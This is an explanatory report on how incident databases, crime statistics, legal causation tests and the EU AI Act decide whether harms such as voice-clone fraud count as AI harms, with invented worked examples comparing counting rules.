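# Attributing harm to AI when it acts through other risks

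## When AI works through another kind of harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people in two ways. Sometimes the system does the damage itself, as when a self-driving car fails to brake and hits a pedestrian. In other cases, a person uses AI to cause a kind of harm that people already caused without it, as when a fraudster clones a young man's voice, calls his grandmother and asks her for bail money. Few people would deny that the crash is an AI harm, even though it will also appear in road statistics. The phone call is harder to classify. It is also fraud, and English law on fraud goes back to a statute of 1275 (ONS, 2018). Whether the grandmother's loss is an AI harm as well, and how much of it, depends on the rule chosen for attributing harm.

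In the second case AI is an *enabling technology*, meaning it makes some other activity, harmful or useful, easier, cheaper or larger. The *channel* is the established kind of harm through which AI acts. Here it is fraud, but it can also be cyberattack, epidemic disease, war or job loss. A *counting rule* determines whether a harm is attributed to AI, and how much of it. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public archive, need such rules to accept or reject reports, and *Defining an "AI Incident"* describes their growing set. Forecasters of catastrophe also need a rule, because they have to decide whether AI is a risk in its own right or a risk factor, a condition that makes some other disaster more likely or more severe.

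The choice matters because the best-documented harms of AI are largely of this second sort. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates misuse and crime as an area of many incidents, rapid growth and substantial actual harm, with strong evidence for cyberattacks and fraud. Its evidence for catastrophic risks comes mainly from capability evaluations and expert assessments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, places scams and fraud under malicious use. It calls them well documented but finds little systematic data on how common or severe they are. The criminologist Maras (2026) writes in *AI crime* that "we don't really know" how pervasive such crime is. Court cases and press releases show how criminals used AI in particular instances but not the overall extent of AI crime,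 and countries have no standard categories or criteria for recording it. Better recording would help only so far, because the people doing it would still have to know which frauds to attribute to AI.

### Five ways to count

The simplest is the *final-channel rule*, which counts the harm only under the channel where it ends. The grandmother's loss is counted as fraud and not as AI harm. At the other extreme, the *involvement rule* counts the whole harm as AI harm whenever anyone used AI at any point, even if a fraudster only used it to correct the spelling in an email.

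Both rules depend only on what happened. The *but-for test*, by contrast, counts a harm as AI harm only if it would not have occurred without AI. This test is all or nothing, so it doesn't work well for a fraud that would have happened without AI but taken less money. *Excess harm* handles that case. It is the actual harm minus the harm expected in a *baseline*, an imagined world without AI or with less capable AI. *Apportionment* divides one harm among its causes so that the shares add up to the whole. Part of the grandmother's loss might be attributed to AI and part to the bank that let the payment through.

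The last three are difficult, but there is a reason to want them. A common theme of the meetings behind the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* was that AI changes the speed and scale of existing dangers and how they interact, so its risk belongs to no single domain. The report uses a formula from national security planning, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence, and argues that AI may affect all three terms. If that is right, AI often multiplies the risk in other entries, and a list with one row for each kind of harm has no natural place to record that effect.

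### Cause, blame and the list

Road safety statisticians faced this problem decades ago with alcohol. *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026), a fact sheet from the US road safety agency NHTSA, counts a fatal crash as alcohol-impaired if at least one driver had a blood alcohol level of .08 grams per decilitre or higher. By that rule, 11,904 people died in alcohol-impaired crashes in 2024, 30 percent of all 39,254 road deaths. This is an involvement rule, and the agency states that the term means only that an impaired driver was in the crash, not that alcohol caused it.

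*The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between alcohol being involved in a crash and causing it. A driver who has been drinking is waiting at a red light when another driver, who is texting, hits the car from behind. If the police or the hospital find alcohol in the first driver's blood, the crash is recorded as alcohol-involved.

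What caused the crash, who is to blame for it, and which list it belongs on are separate questions. Texting caused the crash, which would have happened even if the waiting driver had been sober, and the driver who was texting is to blame. Under the rule in force, the crash still belongs on the alcohol list. People confuse these questions because they all have the same answer in the usual drunk-driving case, where the drunk driver is the one who fails to stop.

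Someone can also be to blame for a death that the list leaves out. Utah's legal limit has been .05 since the end of 2018. A Utah driver at .06 who kills somebody has broken the state's drink-driving law, but the federal count of alcohol-impaired deaths doesn't include the victim.

Blincoe and colleagues estimated how much it matters for alcohol that the list is not a finding about cause. They took relative risks from a study of more than 2,800 crashes and nearly 15,000 drivers in California and Florida. If drivers at some blood alcohol level crash *r* times as often as sober ones, one of every *r* of their crashes would have happened anyway, so alcohol accounts for (*r* − 1)/*r* of them. At .08 and above, *r* is about 18 and the share is 94 percent. Between .01 and .04, *r* is about 1.06 and the share drops to 6 percent. For 2019, they put the economic cost of all crashes involving alcohol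 at $69 billion and the cost of those that alcohol caused at $57 billion.

The involvement rule works fairly well for alcohol because most of the cost comes from crashes with very drunk people, for whom drink nearly always made the difference. For people who had drunk only a little, the same rule would overstate alcohol's role about sixteenfold. Anyone who treats a count of frauds "involving AI" as a measure of what AI caused is assuming that AI, like heavy drinking, nearly always made the difference.

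The rule also needs a way to detect involvement. Even with blood and breath tests, police identified only an estimated 32 percent of drinking drivers in nonfatal crashes, according to an analysis used by Blincoe and colleagues. There is no equivalent test for a cloned voice on a phone call. In the suspected cases Maras describes, the evidence is victims' claims that they heard a loved one screaming or asking for help.

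A rule that suits one of the three questions may work badly for the others. The but-for test, for example, is a reasonable way to establish cause but a poor way to assign blame. If a muffled impersonation would have worked just as well as cloning the grandson's voice, the AI was not a but-for cause of the fraud. The fraudster is still just as guilty, and a company that knowingly sold the tool for fraud shares the blame. Conversely, the call could not have happened without the telephone, but nobody blames the telephone company.

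Statisticians need rules that put each offence in a predictable place and that different clerks will apply in the same way. For example, the 2026 ONS user guide to crime statistics explains that if a thief steals a car and then burns it, the police record only the theft of a vehicle, even though the fire destroyed the car. If there is evidence that someone unconnected with the theft lit the fire, the police also record an arson. The national household survey of crime still records only the theft in that case, because its researchers often could not establish who lit the fire. These rules are meant to make recording consistent, given what the person filling in the table can find out, and not to explain what caused the owner's loss.

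### Crime before and after the computer

Computers raised the same difficulty for crime statistics, and British officials responded with a pair of terms. *Cyber-dependent* crimes, such as hacking or spreading a virus, require a computer or a network. *Cyber-enabled* crimes are old crimes that people can commit without a computer, but computers can increase their scale or reach. ONS gives the example of ticket fraud, in which the buyer pays in advance for tickets that never arrive or turn out to be worthless.

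Two public bodies draw the line between cyber-dependent and cyber-enabled crime differently. ONS classed online shopping and auction scams as cyber-dependent because, by definition, they only occur online. The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, uses a stricter test. Under its *Cybercrime* guidance, a crime is cyber-dependent only if the device is both the tool and the target. An auction scam targets the buyer, and the guidance lists fraudulent sales on auction sites under cyber-enabled fraud.

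Another problem is that the distinction sorts types of crime, while a counting rule often has to deal with single events. Ticket fraud as a type does not need the internet, but a particular ticket fraud may well have needed it if the seller lived abroad and could not have reached the victim any other way. Calling a crime "enabled" therefore leaves open whether that particular crime would have happened without the internet.

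Britain's official crime statistics used something very close to a final-channel rule. ONS explained that cyber crime was not a separate legal offence and had no entry of its own on the list of offences that the police must report for the national statistics. The police recorded each offence under the crime it amounted to, so hacking went under computer misuse, but online harassment went under harassment. Prosecutors treat fraud similarly. CPS guidance points them to the Fraud Act 2006, which applies to online fraud because it focuses on the underlying dishonesty and deception.

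Some crime records still showed that a computer was involved. For some types of crime, the police flagged offences with an online element, and the household survey flags cyber offences too. However, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* found that, because of changes to the survey's questionnaire, figures for flagged frauds from the year ending March 2023 onwards could not be compared with earlier ones. Readers of the statistics had been unable to see how cyber-enabled fraud had changed since 2017. The headline estimates of fraud remained comparable through such changes because statisticians give priority to keeping the crime categories consistent, and the technology used was not a category.

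Maras extends the British split to AI, using an older typology from the criminologist David Wall. Criminals can use AI for crimes against the machine (hacking, malware), crimes using the machine (fraud, harassment) and crimes in the machine, where the content itself is illegal, such as sexual images of children. Maras adds crimes by the machine, which AI systems commit themselves. This last group is the criminal counterpart of the self-driving car case. In the other groups, AI is usually one step further removed from the crime than the computer is. Hacking depends on computers, but people hacked for decades without AI, so a hack with AI's help is cyber-dependent but only AI-enabled. When a language model writes a phishing email, the crime is fraud, which the internet enabled and AI enabled further. A final-channel rule would classify that case as fraud, and a clerk who also ticked the box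 for "online" would still not record AI's role.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a country's police record 1,000 frauds in a year, each with a loss of 100,000 in the local currency, or 100 million in total. The fraudsters used AI in 300 of them. We also know how each of those 300 would have gone without AI, which no real investigator would know.

| Recorded frauds | Did the fraudster use AI? | What would have happened without AI |
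|---|---|---|
| 700 | No | AI made no difference |
| 180 | Yes | The same fraud with the same loss |
| 60 | Yes | The same fraud with half the loss |
| 60 | Yes | No fraud |

The country's banks also use AI to detect fraud, and their systems stopped 100 further frauds that would have cost 100,000 each. The police records don't include these frauds.

The example is simpler than reality, partly because every fraud is the same size and the records are complete. According to ONS, victims in England and Wales reported only about 13 percent of the fraud incidents that the household survey estimated for the year to March 2026. But the example's treatment of stopped frauds is realistic. The case data that British banks supply through their trade association, UK Finance, cover only frauds in which somebody lost money, so they leave out any attempt that a detection system caught in time. UK Finance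 publishes figures on prevented fraud but does not pass them to ONS, because of the risk of double counting.

The final-channel rule is easy for a statistician in the invented country to apply. The yearbook lists 100 million lost to fraud and nothing for AI, so it leaves out both the help AI gave the fraudsters and the help it gave the banks.

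## How incident databases decide what is an AI incident

Crime statistics like the invented country's have no entry for AI, so people who want to study AI's harms have built separate lists. One of the best known is the AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. Its editors read news articles, court filings and other public documents, and open a record for each event that meets their definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an event of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". Because the harm need only be alleged, editors can record what public sources claim without deciding whether every claim is true.

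### From news report to record

Suppose a local newspaper reports the voice-clone call to the grandmother, who sent the bail money. An editor following version 2 of the guide, dated 1 October 2026, first searches for an existing record of the call. If there is none, the editor asks five questions.

1. Is there a specific event? The article gives a date, a town and a victim, so yes. An article about voice-clone scams in general would fail here.
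2. Is an AI system identifiable? The editor need not know which product the fraudster used, but the article has to establish that AI played a part.
3. Is the system causally implicated? It must have helped to produce the harm.
4. Is there harm or credible near harm? The grandmother lost money, which is enough.
5. Is the evidence adequate? At least one source must support the essential facts.

For a phone call, whether an AI system was involved is the least certain point, because the victim's word may be the only evidence that the voice was cloned. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to check whether the source says that AI generated the material or only that someone suspects it. Editors may write "reportedly" where doubt remains, and may reclassify or remove the record if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved.

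The event still qualifies as near harm if a source documents that a bank employee stopped the grandmother as she was about to transfer the money. Something independent of the AI system must have prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power therefore counts as a near-harm case, while one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not.

Editors normally leave out forecasts, general criticism of a product, errors confined to a test or a private draft, demonstrations of a security weakness that nobody has exploited, and ordinary downtime. A source of this kind can still qualify if it documents a concrete event that meets the tests for cause and harm. A source that describes a danger but no event can go into the database as an "issue". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced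 that category after a backlog of such reports had built up. One of its examples is the finding that slight changes to street signs can fool machine-learning systems.

An event can be closely related to AI and still fall outside the database. In one case in the guide, a company running an AI programme exposes its employees' data because of a failure in conventional access controls. Editors leave the event out because no AI component caused the leak, even though AI was the purpose of the programme.

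### What "implicated" means

Under the guide, an AI system is implicated if it made an important contribution to the alleged harm, even if other causes mattered more. Editors apply a but-for test, asking whether the same harm would probably have happened "in substantially the same way" without the system's action or failure to act.

That qualifier makes the test looser than a strict but-for test. If a fraud would have gone ahead without AI but taken half as much money, a strict test would leave it out. Under the looser test, an editor could reasonably decide that the smaller loss is not substantially the same harm and include the fraud in the database.

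The meaning of "way" determines how much looser the test is. If it includes the criminal's method, nearly every use of AI passes and the test becomes an involvement rule, because a call in a cloned voice differs from a call in a muffled one even when the grandmother would have paid either caller. If "way" covers only what happened to the victim, AI must have changed the outcome. The second reading fits the guide better because the question is about the harm, not the crime, but the wording allows both.

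The test is also hard to apply in practice, because a newspaper can report what the fraudster did, but rarely what he would have done without the software. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) described the causal link between an AI system and a harm as inherently counterfactual, and said editors may be unable to establish whether it is true. The guide's default is to include documented harm, so an editor will probably accept an article about a cloned voice even without evidence of what would have happened otherwise. The database may therefore include many events that its own test would exclude if editors knew all the facts.

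### Wider and narrower definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines AI incidents more broadly. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) counts an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Use includes intentional misuse, and financial harm counts as harm to property, so the definition covers fraud. The OECD classes near misses as "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to an incident. If the bank employee saves the grandmother's money, the AI Incident Database would still count the phone call as an incident, while the OECD would count it as a hazard.

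"Leads to" also differs from a but-for test. If the grandmother would have paid a muffled caller too, the voice clone was not a but-for cause of her loss. But the clone was part of how the loss actually happened, so in that sense the use of AI led to it. Read this way, the OECD's definition comes close to an involvement rule, although AI must still have contributed something to the harm. The definition might even cover the excluded data leak if the company had collected the data to train a model, because developing an AI system would then have led indirectly to the leak.

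The OECD applies its definition mainly by machine. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day groups them into events and passes on those that mention AI concepts. Since November 2024, language models have sorted these events. A small model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label the individual articles, and if these labels differ from the event's label, the event takes the most common one among them. For example, an event with three articles changes from incident to hazard if two of them are labelled as hazards. The published steps do not include checking whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

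The OECD monitor also isn't limited to proven harm. It labelled a lawsuit over Google's Gemini in schools an incident, and its model-generated explanation describes the event as involving "realized harm (or at least alleged harm)". In this respect the monitor works much like the AI Incident Database, even though the OECD's definition doesn't contain the word "alleged".

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a form that people can use to report incidents themselves. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. For one mandatory item, the person reporting states how the AI system relates to the incident, and the options cover direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. The form records the kind of link instead of using it to exclude events, so anyone who wants a narrower count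 can filter the entries later. This seems better than a single threshold that readers cannot undo, but poor categories would make the filtered counts unreliable.

The "direct" and "indirect" categories separate system failures from human misuse, regardless of how much difference AI made. Perset and colleagues class a traffic system that adds to congestion during an emergency as a direct link because the system performed badly. They class intentional misuse as indirect because the system may have worked as intended. A scam that could not have happened without voice cloning is therefore indirect, even though a traffic system that made only a small difference is direct. Excluding indirect cases to get a stricter count would remove most AI-enabled crime.

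The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository has the broadest scope. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. Its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, is for events "driven by or relating to" AI, algorithms or automation. AIAAIC is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in controversies to which a system's lack of transparency seems to have contributed. Reviewers check each submission against the repository's criteria, so not every event related to AI is included. Still, a public dispute about an opaque algorithm could qualify even if it caused no injury or loss.

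The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has one of the narrower definitions of AI harm. Its framework, *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), requires that an entity experienced harm or potential harm that can be "directly linked" to the behaviour of an AI system. It is not enough for the AI to be part of a system that caused harm. In 2017, a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to set its brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but the framework does not count the crash as an AI harm. It does count the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018, because the car's AI model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised her late.

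CSET's researchers applied the framework to records in the AI Incident Database, and the database's *CSETv1 Charts* give the results by sector. Seven of 15 annotated incidents in health and social work met CSET's definition, as did four of seven in finance and insurance and 14 of 16 in law enforcement. These samples are small, and an incident can be excluded for reasons other than cause, such as involving a system that CSET doesn't define as AI. But applying the definition removes about half the incidents in health and social work and an eighth of those in law enforcement, so changing the definition can change which sector looks most dangerous as well as the total.

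### Without AI, or with better AI?

Hoffmann and Frase consider AI instrumental enough in causing harm if the victim would have avoided the harm had the AI system been absent or behaved differently. These two baselines can give opposite answers.

A bank's AI system fails to flag a suspicious payment, and the customer loses the money. The customer would also have lost it if the bank had no AI system, but a system that worked properly would have stopped the payment. Perset and colleagues use a nearly identical case to illustrate "failure to act", which they class as a direct link. Atherton and McGregor also list failed detection among the ways a system can be implicated.

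Comparing an AI system with a better one makes sense for a safety engineer who wants to fix it, but is less useful for judging whether there would be less fraud without AI. A detector that catches most frauds would appear in the records only for the ones it misses.

### Three cases under four definitions

The table applies the four definitions to three cases. The answers follow from the published wording and are not rulings by the editors.

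| Definition | Voice-clone scam that took money | Cyberattack partly written by a chatbot | Wrong AI treatment suggestion that a doctor accepted, injuring the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes, unless the victim would have lost about the same without the clone | Only if the attack would otherwise have failed or done substantially different damage | Yes, unless the doctor would probably have made the same mistake alone |
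| OECD | Yes, as misuse | Probably, if the chatbot's code contributed to the damage | Yes, as overreliance |
| AIAAIC | Yes | Probably, as "relating to" AI | Yes |
| CSET | Yes, if the victim would not have lost the money without the clone | Only with a clear chain from the chatbot's output to the damage | Yes, if a correct suggestion would have prevented the injury |

The voice-clone scam is easy to classify as an AI incident, and both CSET and the OECD use similar scams as examples. CSET's Hoffmann and Frase list a 2019 scam, in which a deepfake helped steal several hundred thousand dollars from a British firm, as a tangible AI harm. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* begins its argument for the reporting framework with a scam that used Brad Pitt's name. The victim of a voice-clone scam hears the AI's output directly, so news readers can easily imagine that AI mattered.

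The cyberattack is harder to classify because the chatbot's contribution is unknown. It may have written the one program the attackers could not write themselves, or it may have only tidied up their comments. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to distinguish the AI system's role from ordinary cybersecurity failures, but a report that attackers "used AI" does not give editors enough information to do so. The instructions published by the AI Incident Database do let CSET's annotators answer "maybe" when the link between technology and harm is unclear.

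In the medical case, whether an injury counts as an AI incident can depend on the baseline. Perset and colleagues give a physician accepting a wrong AI suggestion as their example of overreliance, and the OECD would count it once it injured a patient. The AI Incident Database's test depends on what the doctor would have done without the suggestion. If the diagnosis was difficult and most doctors would have made the same error, the incident might fail that test. Under CSET's wording, it is enough that a correct suggestion would have prevented the injury, so CSET's definition, though generally narrower, may include a case that the AI Incident Database's excludes.

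### What counts as one incident

Once an event qualifies, a database must also decide how many records to give it. The AI Incident Database calls each source document a *report* and the editors' account of the event an *incident*. One incident can have many reports, and a later lawsuit or official inquiry normally adds a report to the existing incident instead of starting a new one. When Paeth and colleagues reviewed the database in 2024, it held more than 3,000 reports on more than 750 incidents, or about four reports per incident.

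A *variant* is a separate event that involves the same AI system as a known incident and has substantially similar causes and harms. McGregor and colleagues introduced variants because they expected the curve of generative AI incidents to "soon become vertical". Variants are of limited use for fraud because the victim seldom knows which product cloned the voice. When the system is unknown, Atherton and McGregor prefer a separate record with a link to the similar one.

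A coordinated campaign can count as one incident if a source presents it as a single operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. An event within the campaign can also have its own record if its date, victim, place or consequences make it useful to find separately. Editors link the two records, but they should not create a record for every target just to multiply entries.

The number of records a database gains from the same crimes can depend on how they are reported. Suppose a gang uses cloned voices to take money from 40 grandparents over a month. If the only source is a prosecutor's announcement about the whole operation, the database gains one record. If there is no announcement but local newspapers write about five of the victims, it may gain five. With both kinds of source, it may gain six.

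The OECD's monitor can split the gang's case differently, according to when articles appear. It adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. The monitor also compares new events with old ones and merges some of them, but coverage of the arrests, the trial and the sentence could still leave several entries for one crime. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) concludes that the four-day window probably affects the monitor's counts, because coverage of an incident often continues for months or years. Both the monitor and the AI Incident Database sometimes make the opposite error and treat several related events as a single story.

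What counts as one record therefore differs between databases. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a new registry for failures of AI agents, each record in the AI Incident Database is an incident linked to public reports, each in the OECD monitor is an incident or hazard drawn from clustered news, and each in AIAAIC is an incident or controversy. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew on all three, with 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD. Because the units differ, these figures are not three estimates of the same quantity.

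### Where editors disagreed

The editors of the AI Incident Database have acknowledged that deciding what counts as an incident takes a lot of judgement. In their 2024 review, Paeth and colleagues described four recurring problems: harms without a clear start or end, systems that repeat the same failure many times, harms to society that no individual can point to, and facts that nobody can recover. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal raised several of these problems. An algorithm helped the authorities wrongly accuse families of fraud, and the editors could treat the affair as one incident or each family's case as a separate one.

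Paeth and colleagues reported that annotators applying CSET's categories to the same incidents sometimes disagreed. Better definitions and examples reduced the disagreement but did not remove it, partly because annotators brought different cultural and personal experiences to the work. They did not report how often annotators disagreed.

Hoffmann and Frase indicate that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms than about injuries or financial losses. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed the action. Some people would call that a disappointment, while others would call it emotional distress and therefore harm. With fraud, editors will usually agree that the victim lost money, and any disagreement is more likely to be about what the AI contributed.

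The 2024 findings describe earlier practice, in which, Paeth and colleagues wrote, the core editing method did not explicitly address uncertainty. Under version 2 of the guide, editors should briefly note any doubt that a later editor could not reconstruct. These notes will help people who read individual records, but they don't change totals, in which a doubtful record counts as much as a certain one.

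### What a rising total can mean

The AI Incident Database grew from under 100 incidents in November 2020 to slightly over 400 in December 2022, more than doubling in the last year of that period, according to McGregor and colleagues. It held more than 540 by June 2023 and more than 750 by about August 2024. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, published in April 2026, gives totals of 1,460 incidents for the database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards for the OECD monitor.

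These running totals grew unevenly, by roughly 23 incidents a month in the first half of 2023, about 15 a month over the following fourteen months, and at least 35 a month after that. The figures are rounded, but the dip is hard to explain as a fall in harm, since chatbots and image generators were spreading fast at the time. Changes in the editors' workload or in what newspapers covered seem at least as likely.

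Annual rates for the OECD monitor are uncertain because the OECD's methodology page gives two different figures for how many incidents or hazards the system finds. One is around 10 a day and the other is 30 a day on average, which would be about 3,650 or about 11,000 a year.

News coverage shapes both collections. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures, notes that incident databases miss unreported events and overrepresent large AI companies and developers in English-speaking countries. According to Hoffmann and Frase, more than 99 percent of the reports in the AI Incident Database were in English in 2023. News coverage also favours sudden events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event to report.

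This could bias the trend in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, describes two opposing effects. When AI attracts more attention, people report more incidents even if the harm hasn't changed. As AI becomes routine, each incident is less newsworthy and more go unreported. The paper suggests that underreporting is probably the much larger effect. If so, the totals could level off while harm keeps growing, because local newspapers may no longer cover the kind of voice-clone scam that made headlines in 2019.

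Databases also change their rules over time. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues described recording some harms to society in the database as incidents, including a finding that YouTube recommended election-fraud content disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. Under version 2, a study that shows only an aggregate pattern, with no identifiable events, counts as an issue rather than an incident, so a similar finding might no longer add to the incident total. The OECD changed its method more drastically in November 2024, when it replaced older machine-learning techniques with language models. It is now re-annotating older events in the same way, which should make data from different years more comparable but cannot recover events that the press never covered.

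Atherton and McGregor date an incident by when the event or harm occurred, not by when an editor added it, so the total for a past year such as 2025 can keep growing as editors find older cases. They say coverage depends partly on editor capacity, and they advise researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates without a good measure of exposure, such as how many people used a system and how often.

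A rise in recorded incidents means that the public record contains more alleged events, which is useful to anyone looking for failures to prevent. To conclude that harm has risen, readers also need reason to think that news coverage, editing and inclusion rules stayed about the same. To conclude that AI has become more dangerous per use, they also need to know how many times it was used. These distinctions matter to policymakers as well as researchers, because the OECD built its monitor to inform policy.

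### The invented country's frauds

The rules give different results even in the invented example, where we know what would have happened without AI in each of the 300 frauds that involved it.

| Rule | Frauds counted | Loss counted |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement | 300 | 30 million |
| Would not have occurred "in substantially the same way" | 120 | 12 million |
| Strict but-for | 60 | 6 million |

On the outcome reading, the AI Incident Database's test excludes the 180 frauds that would have caused the same loss without AI. It includes the 60 that would have taken half as much and the 60 that would not have happened. A strict but-for test, applied to each fraud as a whole, includes only the 60 that would not have happened.

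The 12 million includes money that the victims would have lost anyway. In 60 of the 120 frauds, AI doubled the loss from 50,000 to 100,000, but the database cannot record part of an incident, so it counts the full 100,000 for each. The looser threshold therefore overstates the losses caused by AI. The strict test avoids this only by excluding the extra 50,000 that each of those victims lost because of AI.

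All three counts cover only fraudsters' use of AI. If the banks' detection systems screened every payment, each of the 1,000 recorded frauds got past an AI system that was supposed to catch it. Under the OECD's "failure to act" category, somebody could then report all 1,000 as AI incidents, including the 700 in which the fraudster used no AI. The 100 frauds that the banks stopped would not appear as a benefit anywhere. Any in which the fraudster used AI could even enter the AI Incident Database as near harm, because the bank's system was independent of the fraudster's.

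The number of records could be far smaller than any of these counts. If one gang committed all 120 frauds and the newspapers covered only its trial, the AI Incident Database might gain one record. That record would have fields for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved, but none for the amount lost. The OECD's form has an optional field for economic losses.

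## When the law requires a harm to be reported as an AI harm

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI companies to report certain serious harms. A company may be fined if it wrongly decides that its AI did not cause a harm, so it has less freedom than the editors of incident databases, who choose what to record and can correct a doubtful entry later. Each law connects the AI to the harm with a short phrase, such as "directly or indirectly leads to" or "materially contribute". Courts have debated similar phrases for more than a century, mostly in cases about fires, poisons and accidents.

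### What lawyers mean by a cause

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man died after taking heroin and several other drugs, and medical experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin. The dealer faced a much longer sentence under a law that applies when death "results from" the drug sold. The US Supreme Court held that these words required but-for causation and ruled for the dealer, noting that Congress could have written "contributes to" if it had wanted a looser test.

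The but-for test fails when two causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose two attackers, unknown to each other, break into a hospital's network and at the same moment each run a program that would, on its own, wipe all the patient records. A chatbot wrote one attacker's program, and the other attacker wrote his by hand. If the attacker with the chatbot had not attacked, the hospital would still have lost its records, so under the but-for test he did not cause the loss. The same reasoning applies to the other attacker, so under the test neither of them caused it. Lawyers call such a harm *overdetermined*.

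Courts faced this problem with fires. In a Minnesota case from 1920, a fire started by a railway engine merged with another fire and burned a man's property. The court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a "material or substantial element" in the damage, a standard that became known as the *substantial factor* test. The test gives the right answer for the hospital, since each program could have done all the damage alone. But it doesn't specify how large a contribution must be, so two juries could easily disagree about a chatbot that wrote a tenth of the code.

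The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more exact test in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, meaning a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the harm. For the hospital, one such set is the chatbot's program, the attacker's decision to run it, the weak network and the lack of backups. The rest of that set would not have wiped the records without the program, so the program was a cause. The other attacker's handwritten program was also a cause, because it was necessary to a second such set.

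The chatbot's program would pass Wright's test even if the attacker could have written an equally good one himself, because a program that never existed cannot be part of any set. The test is therefore good at identifying what produced a harm but of little use for measuring how much difference AI made.

A separate doctrine deals with *intervening acts*, which are acts by another person between the first act and the harm. Hart and Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that a free, deliberate and informed act by someone else normally relieves the earlier person of responsibility. Many courts now also consider whether the earlier person could have foreseen the later act. The doctrine is mainly about who should pay or be punished. A law that only requires a report need not follow it, but its drafters still have to decide whether to require a report when a fraudster, doctor or terrorist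 causes harm by acting on a model's output.

### "Directly or indirectly" in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system's malfunction, or some other event involving the system, "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The OECD's definition uses the same causal phrase but also covers harm from the mere use of an AI system.

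The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the phrase as a but-for test. An incident counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have happened, or probably would not have happened, without it. Considering the harm's "concrete form" resolves some cases that are difficult under a plain but-for test. If the chatbot's program wiped the hospital's records at two in the morning and the handwritten one would have wiped them at three, the loss at two is a different concrete event, so the chatbot's program caused it. This does not help when both programs run at the same time.

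A harm can be reportable even when a person acts between the AI system and the harm. The Commission's examples of indirect causation include a physician who makes a wrong diagnosis because an AI system misread a scan, a lender who refuses a loan because of a faulty credit score, and a recruiter who considers only the candidates whom a biased system has let through. All of them rely on the system in good faith. The draft limits causation to cases in which people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and excludes incidents due to users' unexpected errors.

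Fraud with a cloned voice is arguably a foreseeable misuse, but it fits the reporting rules poorly in two other ways. The Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a voice cloner that produces a convincing copy has performed as planned. The criteria for serious harm to property, such as damage or loss in value above 5 percent of the purchase price, also suit damaged objects better than stolen money.

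The draft covers only the reporting duty in Article 73, which applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if somebody has died, and within two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement.

It is unclear whether this duty has any practical effect yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives a start date of 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for obligations on systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement more narrowly, as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's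 third chapter. On that description, Article 73 has started to apply, because it is in a different chapter. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a provider could reasonably argue that it has nothing to report until those rules apply.

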